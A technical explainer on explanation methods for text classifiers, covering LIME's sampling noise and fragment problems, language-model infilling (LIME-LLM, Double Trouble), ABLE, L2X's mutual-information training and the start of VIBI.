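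### Sampling noise

Even if the surrogate's exact coefficient for a word is not zero, LIME estimates it from a random sample. The usual formula for the standard error of a regression coefficient, with n perturbations of equal weight, gives approximately

$$\text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{6\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where σ² is the variance in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate leaves unexplained. For the ten redundant words, σ² is about 0.06. The standard error is then roughly 0.01 with 5,000 perturbations and 0.03 with 500. A coefficient of 0.045 stands out clearly in the first case. In the second it does not, and in a text with a few hundred distinct words some irrelevant ones will score higher by chance. One run may list a given word among the most important, and the next may leave it out.

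This formula also helps to assess an argument by Vo and colleagues. A text with d distinct words has 2^d possible patterns of deletion, far too many to try. They argue that because very few of these patterns preserve the original prediction, a simple linear model will struggle to learn anything useful from a limited sample.

The first half of this argument is true but matters less than it seems. LIME's surrogate estimates only d + 1 numbers, so it doesn't need the output for every pattern. The precision of each estimate depends on the number of perturbations, much as the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. The formula for the standard error contains no 2^d. The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, so with 5,000 perturbations the formula gives a standard error of at most about 0.017, whether a text has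 50 distinct words or 200. (For 500 words, the number of coefficients raises it by only about 5%.) The formula treats the surrogate's errors as random noise of constant size, which is only roughly right, but correcting for this would not introduce a 2^d term.

The second half of the argument depends on how an explainer draws its perturbations. Suppose a classifier needs ten particular words to all be present. LIME often deletes only a few words, so about 1 in 11 of its perturbations of a long text keeps all ten, or about 450 out of 5,000. An explainer that deleted each word with probability one half would keep all ten in only 1 in 1,024 perturbations, or about five out of 5,000. The argument is much stronger against that kind of explainer than against LIME's procedure for text.

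Vo and colleagues report that AIM performed better with perturbations drawn from a learned distribution than with ones drawn by a fixed rule. Some perturbations may well be more informative than others, which is a reason to choose them carefully, but this doesn't show that LIME needs to cover 2^d patterns. Noise and misfit limit LIME, and a larger sample reduces only the noise.

Tan, Tian and Li found a more specific cause of instability in images. In *GLIME* (2023), they explained one image twice with 16,384 perturbations each time, and the two explanations had an overlap below 0.4 by the measure that Lopardo and Garreau used. LIME divides an image into regions, removes each with probability one half, and then weights the resulting perturbations. With 20 regions at the default setting, the weight is about 10⁻⁷ for a perturbation that lacks one region and about 10⁻⁷⁰ for one that lacks half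 of them. With weights this small, the penalty on large coefficients has more influence than the data, so the estimates end up close to zero. Their remedy is to draw mostly lightly altered images and weight them all equally. This converges to the same explanation as LIME with far fewer perturbations.

With LIME's default settings for text, a perturbation that keeps half the words still has a weight of 0.50 and the penalty hardly matters, so the diagnosis doesn't apply. It would be more relevant with a much smaller bandwidth. Researchers sometimes cite findings about LIME's instability without saying whether they concern images, tables or text, but the weights differ so much between these types of data that results for one can be badly misleading about another.

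*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) used LIME to explain predictions of BERT and two related language models from 2019 on three collections of documents. It varied the number of perturbations between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with one based on the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two of the collections and 71.5% on film reviews. Explanations were less stable for longer documents. On the film reviews, small changes in the number of perturbations made a big difference below about 4,000.

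These figures do not measure how well two runs with 5,000 perturbations would agree. An explanation from 1,000 perturbations is noisier than one from 5,000, so including samples that small probably lowers the average. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier study of text for using only 500 perturbations, which they say greatly overstates LIME's instability. This fits the calculation above, in which the standard error is about three times as large with 500 perturbations as with 5,000.

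They also showed that small changes to a text can cause large changes in its explanation. In a description of a patient's symptoms, they replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The classifier still predicted peptic ulcers, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place in LIME's explanation to eleventh. An algorithm had searched for substitutions that would change the explanation as much as possible, so this result is not typical of rewordings. LIME may also not be at fault, since the classifier itself may have relied less on "joint" in the reworded text.

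More perturbations reduce the noise, but a user needs to know how many are enough. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) proposed a test for this in *S-LIME* and tried it on tables and medical time series. Their version of LIME adds features to the explanation one at a time. At each step, it compares the two leading candidates and estimates whether a fresh sample would put them in the same order. If that isn't likely enough, it draws more perturbations and starts again. Halving the gap between two candidates quadruples the number of perturbations needed.

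On a random forest trained on breast cancer data, 20 runs of LIME with 1,000 perturbations produced lists of five features with an average overlap of 0.59. S-LIME, with up to 10,000 perturbations, raised this to 0.85. The difference was greater for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 features. For two patients, the average overlaps were 0.26 and 0.18 with LIME, and 1.0 and 0.78 with S-LIME, which could use up to 100,000 perturbations. These results are evidence that sampling noise caused much of the variation between runs. They don't show that S-LIME would beat LIME with the same number of perturbations, because S-LIME could use many more.

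S-LIME needs an upper limit on sample size because no sample is large enough to rank two equally important features reliably. The ten redundant words all have the same coefficient, so an explanation that lists five of them chooses those five by chance. Two such lists overlap by only about 0.35 on average. Every word in both lists is correct, but each list omits five equally important words. Listing all ten would remove this instability without extra computation.

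Other texts can also reduce sampling noise, but a larger sample from the text being explained would reduce it just as well. As with the thousand reviews containing "superb", the other texts only save computing time.

### Fragments that are unlike real texts

LIME tests a classifier on fragments of text, although the classifier was trained on whole texts. That training does not ensure that it handles these off-distribution inputs sensibly. Amoukou and Brunel make the same point about tabular data, where LIME varies each feature separately and can produce combinations that never occur in the dataset.

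Suppose that a word raises a classifier's output by 0.1 when at least 60% of the text remains, but lowers it by 0.15 in shorter fragments, which are unlike the classifier's training data. For a long text at the default settings, LIME gives the word a coefficient of about −0.002. The word is therefore missing from the explanation, even though it affects the output for the full text and every lightly edited version of it. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the coefficient would still be close to zero. Deleting only that word from the full text gives a better answer here, because it reveals the 0.1 effect.

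The numbers are invented. It is hard to measure how often this happens with real classifiers, because one has to separate odd behaviour on fragments from genuine interactions between words. Zhu and colleagues found that distant perturbations influence LIME's top words, so odd behaviour on fragments could affect explanations, but their finding does not establish that it does.

Developers can deliberately build a classifier so that LIME misses a feature. Zhou and colleagues recount that other researchers had built classifiers that detect perturbed inputs and behave differently on them, which can hide a model's bias from LIME. For example, someone could conceal a classifier's reliance on a person's nationality by making it ignore nationality whenever the input looks like one of LIME's samples. LIME would then correctly describe how the classifier treats these fragments but miss its use of nationality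 on real people.

Unlike the review alone, other texts can show which fragments of a review look like real reviews and what people might plausibly have written in place of the missing words. But an explainer has to use other texts for this purpose. AIM only blanks out words, so its perturbations can be just as strange as LIME's. Another option is to have a language model, which has learned from a vast number of texts, replace the deleted words with plausible alternatives.

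## Do fluent perturbations solve the problem?

LIME can leave out a word for several reasons, and the classifier's odd behaviour on fragments looks the easiest to fix. A language model can fill the gaps so that every perturbation reads like a real text, which is called infilling. In the list z, a 1 still means that the original word remains, but a 0 now means that the language model has replaced it. The rest of LIME can stay as it is, including the linear surrogate.

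An infiller has learned from other texts which words tend to occur together, so its perturbations bring global information into the explanation, even though the explainer still works on one text at a time. But this information is about language, not about how the classifier treats other texts. Infilling also changes what LIME estimates, from the effect of deleting a word to the effect of replacing it with a plausible alternative.

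### The same review with words deleted and replaced

The invented classifier gives 0.7 for the earlier review, "Long film, dull plot, superb acting". Suppose an infiller receives this review with one word blanked out and generates three candidate words for the gap. The table shows invented probabilities for these words and the classifier's output for each resulting review.

| Blanked word | Proposed words, with probability and output | Average output | Effect if replaced | Effect if deleted |
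|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superb (30%): 0.7; decent (50%): 0.3; awful (20%): 0 | 0.36 | +0.34 | +0.40 |
| dull | dull (40%): 0.7; thin (40%): 0.9; awful (20%): 0.6 | 0.76 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| long | long (50%): 0.7; short (40%): 0.7; awful (10%): 0.5 | 0.68 | +0.02 | 0 |

"Dull" loses most of its score when infilling replaces deletion. Deletion compares the review with one that has no complaint about the plot, while infilling compares it with other things a reviewer might have written there, some of them worse. "Long" gains a small positive score, although the classifier ignores it in this review, because the reviewer might have written "awful" instead. These scores are correct, but they measure each word against its likely replacements rather than against its absence, and the averages resemble those that L2X is meant to learn.

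### Words that the context gives away

In the table, the infiller sometimes puts the original word back. If it does so with probability p, the word's effect becomes

$$(1-p)\left(f(x)-\bar f_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where the last term is the classifier's average output with the other proposed words. The effect can't exceed 1 − p, however heavily the classifier relies on the word. If the infiller restored "superb" 90% of the time and otherwise chose "decent", the effect would fall from 0.4 to 0.04.

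Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that this happens often. They studied input marginalisation, a 2020 method that blanks out one word at a time and averages the classifier's output over BERT's suggested replacements. In one example, the classifier decides whether two sentences contradict each other. The first says that people are preparing hot air balloons for takeoff, and the second that they are preparing cars for racing. BERT restored "hot", "air" and "balloons" with probabilities of 99.97%, 99% and 96%. All three words received scores near zero, and the scores stayed there each of the three times the researchers replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers.

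Across three datasets, BERT's first suggestion was the original word in 49%, 59% and 65% of cases. When it was, BERT gave it an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the effect to less than 0.2. (Input marginalisation reports differences on a logarithmic scale, where the limit is looser.)

A reader who sees "air balloons" can easily guess that the word before it is "hot", so a near-zero score for "hot" makes some sense. But the score doesn't show whether the classifier responds to "hot", because the explainer hardly ever tests the classifier on a text without it.

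Single-word deletion needed little repair. Deleting one word lowered the accuracy of Pham and colleagues' classifiers by only 1 to 5 percentage points, and they found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than plain deletion. LIME's fragments, which are missing half the words on average, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Some of that loss is expected when half the evidence is gone, so it doesn't measure how strangely the classifier behaves on fragments. But the larger loss suggests that infilling could help LIME more than it could help single-word deletion.

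### Infilling inside LIME

Pham and colleagues had BERT fill the gaps in LIME's perturbations of film-review sentences. To test the resulting explanations, they deleted the 30% of words with the highest scores from every sentence and trained new classifiers on what was left. If an explainer has found the informative words, the new classifiers should do badly. Their accuracy was 77.5% after deletions chosen by ordinary LIME and 70.8% after deletions chosen by LIME with infilling, compared with 85.6% after random deletions. With 10% of words deleted, the two versions of LIME differed by only 1.5 points.

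This is some evidence for infilling, but the test shows which words a new classifier needs, and the original classifier may have relied on others. Infilling did not bring the explanations closer to the words that people had marked as important. LIME's agreement with those markings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.568 without infilling and 0.557 with it.

Pham and colleagues also trained BERT further on film reviews before using it as the infiller. This should have helped if LIME's problem was a lack of suitable texts. BERT became better at guessing missing words in reviews, but agreement with people stayed at 0.557, and in the retraining tests the specialised infiller did better in some conditions and worse in others.

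Comparisons of this kind can easily favour one side, because an explainer tends to do well on a test that alters texts the way the explainer does. When Pham and colleagues judged explanations by deleting the top words, input marginalisation came last of four methods on both datasets they tried. When they had BERT replace the top words instead, it came first on both.

### LIME-LLM

Large language models can write more convincing replacements than BERT, and can follow instructions about them. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, used one to generate neighbours of a text that cover all the classes and may contain words the text lacks. Mihaila, Polat and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that a free paraphrase may alter wording, syntax and tone at once, so a regression cannot tell which change affected the classifier. Their own method fixes the changes in advance:

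1. It chooses a mask, which states which words stay and which ones the language model must replace.
2. The language model writes exactly one text for that mask, and must keep the other words verbatim.
3. The classifier scores the text, and a linear surrogate learns from the masks and scores. Texts count for more if they resemble the original in wording and in meaning.

LIME-LLM makes 20 such texts per explanation. It prompts the language model to choose replacements that preserve the predicted class in half of them and push the prediction towards another class in the other half. In the second half, it also gives priority to masking words that probably matter, such as strong sentiment words.

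Mihaila and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the infiller and explained BERT classifiers' predictions on 50 texts from each of three datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They kept only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a word people marked as a reason for the label gets a higher score than a word they didn't mark. Random scores give 0.5. Besides LIME and LLiMe, they tested SHAP, which also removes words but combines the results with a formula from game theory, and integrated gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals.

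| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on every dataset, and Mihaila and colleagues report improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, integrated gradients did better than LIME-LLM on film reviews and slightly better on hateful posts. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's failure on ungrammatical sentences to its broken fragments, which they say provide no signal. But an explainer with no signal would score about 0.5, and LIME scored 0.255, which means it consistently ranked the marked words below the others. SHAP, which also removes words, scored 0.544.

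One possible cause is that the comparison used LIME's scores for a fixed class rather than for the class the classifier predicted. With two classes, this reverses the signs whenever the classifier predicts the other class. The ungrammatical sentences all belong to one class, so every ranking would be reversed, and the corrected score would be 1 − 0.255 = 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. The film reviews were half positive and half negative, so the errors would cancel out and give a score of about 0.5, close to the 0.510 in the table. This is only a guess based on the pattern of the numbers, and someone would need to check the code to confirm it. Until then, the margin over SHAP is more reliable than the margin over LIME.

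The measure is also limited because it compares explanations with people's reasons rather than the classifier's. Suppose a sentiment classifier relied on the name of a studio. An explainer that masks sentiment words because they look important, and asks for replacements that reverse the sentiment, might miss this and still agree well with people. It is also unclear how independent the human reasons were. According to the paper's main text, two people labelled the film reviews and ungrammatical sentences independently, but according to an appendix, they checked reasons that a language model had proposed.

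Asking for a particular class can also distort the scores. If LIME-LLM masks "long" in our review and asks for a negative text, the language model could write "Awful film, dull plot, superb acting", which lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.5. The mask records only that "long" is gone, so this sample pushes the surrogate towards a positive score for "long", although "awful" caused the whole change. Replacements that preserve the class would reduce this error but not remove it. The method also no longer estimates an average over texts that people would plausibly write, because the prompt specifies the class.

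Twenty texts are few for a regression. A sentence with 20 distinct words requires 20 coefficients and an intercept, one number more than the data can determine, so the result also depends on the penalty on large coefficients. LIME normally uses 5,000 perturbations, but Mihaila and colleagues chose 20, partly to limit the cost. With Claude, the 150 explanations took 58 minutes, about 23 seconds each. LLiMe took 11 hours and failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

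The choice of infiller also affects the explanation of the same classifier. On film reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 with Claude, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. On hateful posts, the scores were 0.626, 0.659 and 0.550. A language model that avoids slurs or handles a dialect poorly will produce a skewed set of alternatives, and the user may attribute the infiller's bias to the classifier.

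### Looking for the boundary instead

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) seeks better perturbations without a language model by searching for inputs at which the classifier's prediction changes. It adds a little random noise to the input, then looks for the smallest further change that flips the predicted class. From this new point, it looks for the smallest change that flips the class back. The resulting pair of points lies on either side of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. ABLE collects about 150 such pairs and fits a linear model to them.

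Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE on six tabular datasets and three kinds of neural network. They used R² to measure how well each surrogate fitted the classifier. The best version of ABLE beat every rival method in 16 of the 18 combinations. Three of the versions use the network's gradients, so they do not treat it as a black box. The fourth, which needs only the network's outputs, had an average R² of 0.83, compared with 0.50 for LIME, and beat every rival in 12 of the 18 combinations.

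However, Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on samples from its own neighbourhood, so the results aren't directly comparable. ABLE's neighbourhood was very small, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough region. This objection applies less to the stability results, which show a smaller difference between the methods. When the researchers added slight noise to an input, the average overlap between the top five features before and after was between 0.90 and 0.93 for the versions of ABLE, and 0.88 for LIME.

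ABLE suggests that a per-instance explainer can choose better samples without using other data. Khadka and colleagues leave text to future work, and moving from tables to text is a large step because a word can't be changed by 1% the way an income can. A version for text would have to search among whole words, and would probably need a language model to keep the results readable.

### What better samples leave unrepaired

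Fluent perturbations add words to the samples that are absent from the original text, but those words don't necessarily appear in the explanation. LIME-LLM has one coefficient for each word of the original text, so it attributes the effect of an inserted "awful" to the word it replaced. LLiMe, by Angiulli and colleagues, also reports which edits would most influence the classifier. For a support request that lacks an order number, these edits could include adding one.

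Infilling can make redundancy worse. Suppose again that a review has m words like "superb", any one of which is enough for a positive classification, and that the infiller puts another sufficient word into each gap with probability q, independently of the other gaps. The output is then 0 only if LIME removes all m words and the infiller replaces none of them with a sufficient word. The second condition has probability (1 − q)^m, and each of LIME's coefficients shrinks by exactly this factor because the coefficients are linear in the classifier's output. For ten words and q = 0.2, the factor is 0.11, so with equal weights a coefficient of 0.045 falls to about 0.005. If "wonderful" appears elsewhere in the review, a fluent infiller may well insert another word of praise, which would raise q.

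Fluent perturbations also leave the form of the surrogate unchanged. A surrogate that adds up one score per word still can't represent an interaction like the one in "not bad", however natural the perturbations are.

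## How does L2X learn from many texts to explain one?

L2X looks for the k words in a text that reveal the most about the classifier's output, where the user chooses k. It judges how much a set of words reveals by the classifier's outputs on other texts that contain the same words, and it uses no perturbations or linear surrogate. Chen and colleagues define this aim using mutual information, then derive an approximation that two neural networks can learn.

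### What L2X tries to maximise

The mutual information between two random quantities X and Y measures how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

The mutual information between X and Y is zero if they are independent. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. In L2X, X is a random text, and Y is a random label drawn from the probabilities the classifier gives for that text.

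Suppose a corpus consists of four equally common reviews, and the invented classifier from the earlier examples gives these outputs:

| Review | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| Superb acting, dull plot | 0.7 |
| Superb acting, awful plot | 0.7 |
| Superb film | 0.9 |
| Dull plot | 0.3 |

Before reading a review, we know only that its label is positive with probability 0.65, the average of the four outputs. This leaves 0.934 bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). Reading the review reduces the uncertainty to 0.778 bits on average. Some uncertainty remains because the classifier outputs only a probability. The mutual information is the difference, 0.156 bits.

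The selector picks a set S of k words from each text. Writing X_S for the words it picks, L2X's aim is

$$\max_{\text{selectors}}\; I(X_S;Y)$$

In the small corpus, this means finding a rule for picking words that preserves as much as possible of the 0.156 bits. Chen and colleagues prove that the best rule picks, for each text x, the set

$$S^*(x)=\arg\min_S\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(Y\mid x_S)}\;\Big|\;x\right]$$

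where P(Y | x_S) is the distribution of the label given only the selected words. The quantity to be minimised is the expected length of a coded message. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome that it treats as having probability p, so likely outcomes get short messages. Imagine designing a code for the label after reading only the selected words, while the label itself comes from the classifier's output for the full text. The message is shortest on average if the selected words alone imply the same probabilities as the full text.

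The proof uses the fact that the mutual information equals a constant minus the average code length over all texts. Minimising the code length for each text separately therefore maximises the mutual information.

### Why L2X and LIME can rank words differently

For the first review, "Superb acting, dull plot", with k = 1, we find P(Y | x_S) for each word by averaging the classifier's output over all the reviews that contain it. "Acting" occurs in two reviews, both with an output of 0.7, so its average equals the output for this review. "Superb" also occurs in "Superb film", which raises its average to 0.77. LIME instead deletes words from this review alone.

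| Word | Average output of reviews containing it | Code length in bits | Output for the word alone | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0 |
| superb | 0.77 | 0.898 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| plot | 0.57 | 0.936 | 0.5 | 0 |
| dull | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

L2X's criterion ranks "acting" first and "dull" last. LIME ranks "superb" first and "dull" second, and gives "acting" zero weight. L2X's criterion puts "dull" last because reviews containing that word are less positive on average than this one, so the word is a poor predictor of this review's output.

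Such a small corpus exaggerates the difference. In thousands of reviews, "acting" would appear in both good and bad ones, so its average would probably be close to the overall average. But words that reliably appear with an influential word would still get credit.

An explainer can use other texts without crediting "acting" for the words that tend to appear with it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for a different average, which fixes the chosen feature and draws the others from the dataset regardless of the chosen feature's value. In our corpus, this means inserting the word into every review that lacks it. Inserting "acting" leaves the average output at 0.65, while inserting "superb" raises it to 0.75.

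Researchers have long disputed which of the two averages SHAP and related methods should use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither is right in general, since one follows the model and the other follows the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats the choice as dependent on the purpose. It recommends using the average that ignores dependence between features to debug a model, and L2X's kind of average to measure how well features predict the output on realistic data.

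### How the two networks learn

L2X can't calculate P(Y | x_S) directly. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten words from a review of 400, and most of these sets occur in no other review. It therefore trains the approximator to estimate the distribution. To see why this works, we can write the mutual information as

$$I(X_S;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(Y\mid X_S)\right]+H(Y)$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, which the selector can't change. For any other distribution Q,

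$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(Y\mid X_S)\right]\ge\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)\right]$$

because a code designed for the wrong probabilities is never shorter on average. If the approximator outputs 0.5 for "acting" when the correct average is 0.7, the code length for our review rises from 0.881 bits to 1 bit. The right-hand side, plus H(Y), is called a variational lower bound on the mutual information. Training raises this bound by improving both the selection of words and the approximator's estimates.

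A single approximator handles every possible set of selected words. It receives the text as a list of word vectors, with those of unselected words set to zero. In the film-review experiment with individual words, the approximator first averages these vectors, so it ignores word order. It can't distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good" if the selector picks all three words in both. This makes the bound looser than it would be with a better approximator.

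The selector is harder to train. It gives every word a score, and words with higher scores are more likely to be selected. Neural networks learn from how tiny changes affect the result, but each word is either selected or left out, so a tiny change in the scores would usually have no effect to learn from.

Chen and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. To draw a word at random with probabilities p_i, one can add a random number G_i to each log p_i and take the word with the largest total, provided that G_i = −log(−log u_i) and u_i is uniform between 0 and 1. The relaxation replaces the step of taking the largest total with a smooth formula:

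$$C_i=\frac{\exp\left((\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left((\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\right)}$$

The number τ is called the temperature. Suppose that "superb", "dull" and "acting" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their random numbers are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.4. "Dull" has the largest total. At the temperature that L2X uses, 0.1, the three values of C are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00, which is close to selecting "dull" alone. At a temperature of 1, the values would be 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. At both temperatures, the values change smoothly with the scores, so the selector can learn from them.

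For k words, L2X repeats the draw k times with fresh random numbers and keeps the largest value that each word received:

$$V_i=\max_{j=1,\dots,k}C_i^{\,j}$$

The same word can come up in more than one draw, so the selection sometimes contains fewer than k words. With the probabilities above and k = 2, this happens 38% of the time, but only in training, because the finished explainer takes the k words with the highest scores.

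The complete training objective is

$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y P(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha(V\odot X,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the selector's weights, which determine V, and α for those of the approximator g. The symbol ⊙ means that each word's vector is multiplied by its value of V. At each training step, L2X takes a batch of texts, records the classifier's output for each one, and selects words softly as described. It then adjusts both networks so that the approximator comes closer to the classifier's output. The texts don't need correct labels. (VIBI, a later learned explainer, adds another term to this objective.)

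During L2X's training, the classifier processes only complete texts, so L2X, unlike LIME, doesn't depend on the classifier's output for fragments. Training also needs few classifier runs. The training set in the film-review experiment has 25,000 reviews, and running the classifier once on each takes as many runs as five LIME explanations at the default settings. Most of the computation goes into training L2X's two networks.

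L2X explains a new text with a single pass through the selector, without using the approximator or the classifier. Chen and colleagues timed 10,000 explanations on small artificial datasets, using one graphics card, and L2X was much faster than LIME even with its training time included. But the explanation depends on what the selector learned earlier. Salesforce's documentation, *L2X (learning to explain) for text classification*, warns that the quality of the explanations depends heavily on the trained network, including its structure and training settings.

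### Where the other texts come in

Other texts affect an L2X explanation through the averages and through the selector's shared weights, but only the averages are essential. If we could calculate every average exactly and try every set of words, we could find the best set for each text without training a selector.

However, the approximator may not learn these averages correctly. Covert and colleagues prove that a network trained this way learns the average over all texts containing the selected words if the words are chosen independently of the text. In L2X, the choice depends on the text because the selector reads it before choosing.

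The four reviews show what can go wrong when k = 1. The best rule picks "acting" from "Superb acting, dull plot" and "dull" from "Dull plot". The approximator then receives "dull" only when the review is "Dull plot", so it learns an output of 0.3 instead of the correct average, 0.5. The selection conveys more than the word's meaning, which is the start of what researchers call encoding. Covert and colleagues note that REAL-X, a later method, addresses this problem by changing how the approximator is trained.

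### Results on artificial data

In 2018, Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four artificial datasets of numbers where they knew which features determined the label. They trained a small neural network on each dataset and explained its predictions with L2X, LIME, SHAP and three methods that use the network's gradients. They set k to the number of relevant features. For each of 10,000 inputs, they recorded the median rank that each explainer gave to the relevant features.

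Each input has at least ten features. In the table, a higher value of the quantity in the second column makes a label of 1 more likely:

| Dataset | What determines the label | L2X compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | the product X₁X₂ | L2X better |
| Orange skin | the sum of the squares of X₁ to X₄, minus 4 | both near the optimum |
| Nonlinear additive | a formula in X₁ to X₄, given below | L2X better |
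| Switch | X₁ decides whether the orange-skin rule applies to X₂–X₅ or the additive formula to X₆–X₉ | L2X better |

L2X tied with SHAP and one of the gradient methods on XOR, and beat every other method on the last two datasets.

The XOR result shows the benefit of scoring sets of features instead of adding up individual scores. Neither X₁ nor X₂ gives any information about the label by itself, but together they do. L2X also needed the right k, because with k = 1 its objective would not favor X₁ or X₂ over the irrelevant features.

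The other two wins are harder to interpret. The nonlinear additive formula is

$$-100\sin(2X_1)+2|X_2|+X_3+e^{-X_4}$$

The first term is usually much larger in magnitude than the others. The distribution of X₁ implies that this term is greater than 10 or less than −10 for about 94% of inputs, while the other three terms add up to about 3 on average. If the neural network learned this formula accurately, X₁ alone determined most predictions. Yet in the test, X₂, X₃ and X₄ count as relevant to every input.

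L2X selects four features for each input. It can learn from the whole dataset that X₂, X₃ and X₄ occasionally matter and then select them every time. A per-instance explainer may rank them low for a particular input because they hardly affected that prediction, and the test would count this as a mistake. The switch dataset uses the same formula for about half its inputs. Part of L2X's advantage may therefore come from selecting features that matter elsewhere in the dataset.

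The median rank also can't show whether L2X found X₁, the control-flow feature in the switch dataset. If an explainer ranks the other four relevant features 1 to 4 and X₁ 10th, the median is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking.

### Results on film reviews

Chen and colleagues also explained two classifiers of IMDB film reviews, each about 90% accurate. The reviews averaged 231 words. For the first classifier, a small convolutional network, L2X picked ten words per review. The researchers then blanked out all the other words and ran the classifier again. The share of reviews for which it still gave its original answer, called post-hoc accuracy, was apparently 90.8%. A misprint in the paper's table leaves some doubt about this figure, and the text gives it only as over 90%.

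Crowd workers judged the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten words alone. They agreed with the classifier in 84.4% of cases, slightly more than the 83.3% the paper cites for people who read the full reviews. But the 84.4% excludes reviews the workers called neutral, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

The second classifier used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order, first on the words of each sentence and then on the sentences. L2X picked one sentence from each review, which had about eleven on average. Post-hoc accuracy was 84.9% in the paper's table and 84.4% in its text. People who read only the chosen sentence agreed with the classifier 77.4% of the time.

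None of the film-review tests included LIME or any other explainer, or even ten words chosen at random. They show that L2X's selections usually preserve the classifier's answer, but they can't show that it does better than LIME. (Other researchers have since compared the two on text.)

L2X learns which words predict the classifier's output on whole texts, but post-hoc accuracy is measured by running the classifier on a few words and many blanks. In our small corpus, "acting" is the best single word for L2X, yet the classifier returns 0.5 for "acting" alone, so the test wouldn't reliably give the original answer. "Superb" alone gives 0.9 and passes. The high post-hoc accuracy suggests that this conflict is uncommon in film reviews, where words of praise and complaint both predict the classifier's output and influence it.

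A high post-hoc accuracy doesn't rule out omissions either. For "Superb acting, dull plot", an explanation that leaves out "dull" passes by a wider margin than one that includes it, because the output rises from 0.7 to 0.9. L2X's training objective is stricter because it compares probabilities rather than final answers, so it can reward selecting a word that makes the estimate less positive.

### Why the number of words matters

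Chen and colleagues leave the choice of k to the user, though they say that it can also be tuned. Vo and colleagues trained L2X separately for three values of k and measured its post-hoc accuracy on film reviews, offensive posts and news articles:

| Dataset | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.4% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| Offensive posts | 70.2% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| News articles | 85.8% | 90.1% | 88.8% |

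Selecting more words didn't always help. On film reviews, common function words and punctuation made up 11% of the selected words at k = 5 and 19% at k = 20. For one horror film review, the lists of ten and twenty words even included the filler symbol used to pad short texts.

The selected words also changed in surprising ways. In an enthusiastic review of the dance show *Riverdance*, L2X's top five words included "amazing". Its top ten left that word out but included "butler" (a performer's surname) and "obvious". In the top twenty, "amazing" came ninth.

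L2X's objective allows such changes, because the best set of two words doesn't have to contain the best single word. In "Superb acting, dull plot", "acting" is best for k = 1. For k = 2, five of the six possible pairs imply an output of exactly 0.7, including "superb" with "dull", so the objective doesn't favour pairs that contain "acting". Redundancy makes the best single word more likely to be left out, since a word adds little to a set that already contains similar evidence. Covert and colleagues warn that methods like L2X may keep only one of several correlated features, which can mislead users. L2X doesn't always leave out similar words, though. For the *Riverdance* review it chose "loved", "favourite", "energetic", "brilliant" and "amazing", and two of its five words for a news article were separate occurrences of "Yahoo".

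Chance may also have contributed to these differences, because each value of k required training new networks. Training L2X several times with the same k and comparing the selected words would show how much chance matters. A user who wants consistent lists of different lengths can train one selector and cut off its ranking at different points, but the selection is optimised only for the k used in training.

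## What does an information bottleneck add?

L2X looks for words that predict the classifier's output, regardless of how much else those words reveal about the text. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduces VIBI, which has a selector and an approximator like L2X's but adds a penalty for selecting words that reveal too much about the text. The penalty comes from the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. Under this principle, a good summary of data keeps what helps to predict a quantity of interest and discards the rest.

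VIBI's objective is

$$\max_{\text{selectors}}\; I(t,y)-\beta\,I(x,t)$$

As before, x is the text and y is the classifier's label, while t is the text with all but the k selected words blanked out. The first term is the mutual information that L2X maximises. The second term measures how much the selected words reveal about the text, and β sets its weight.

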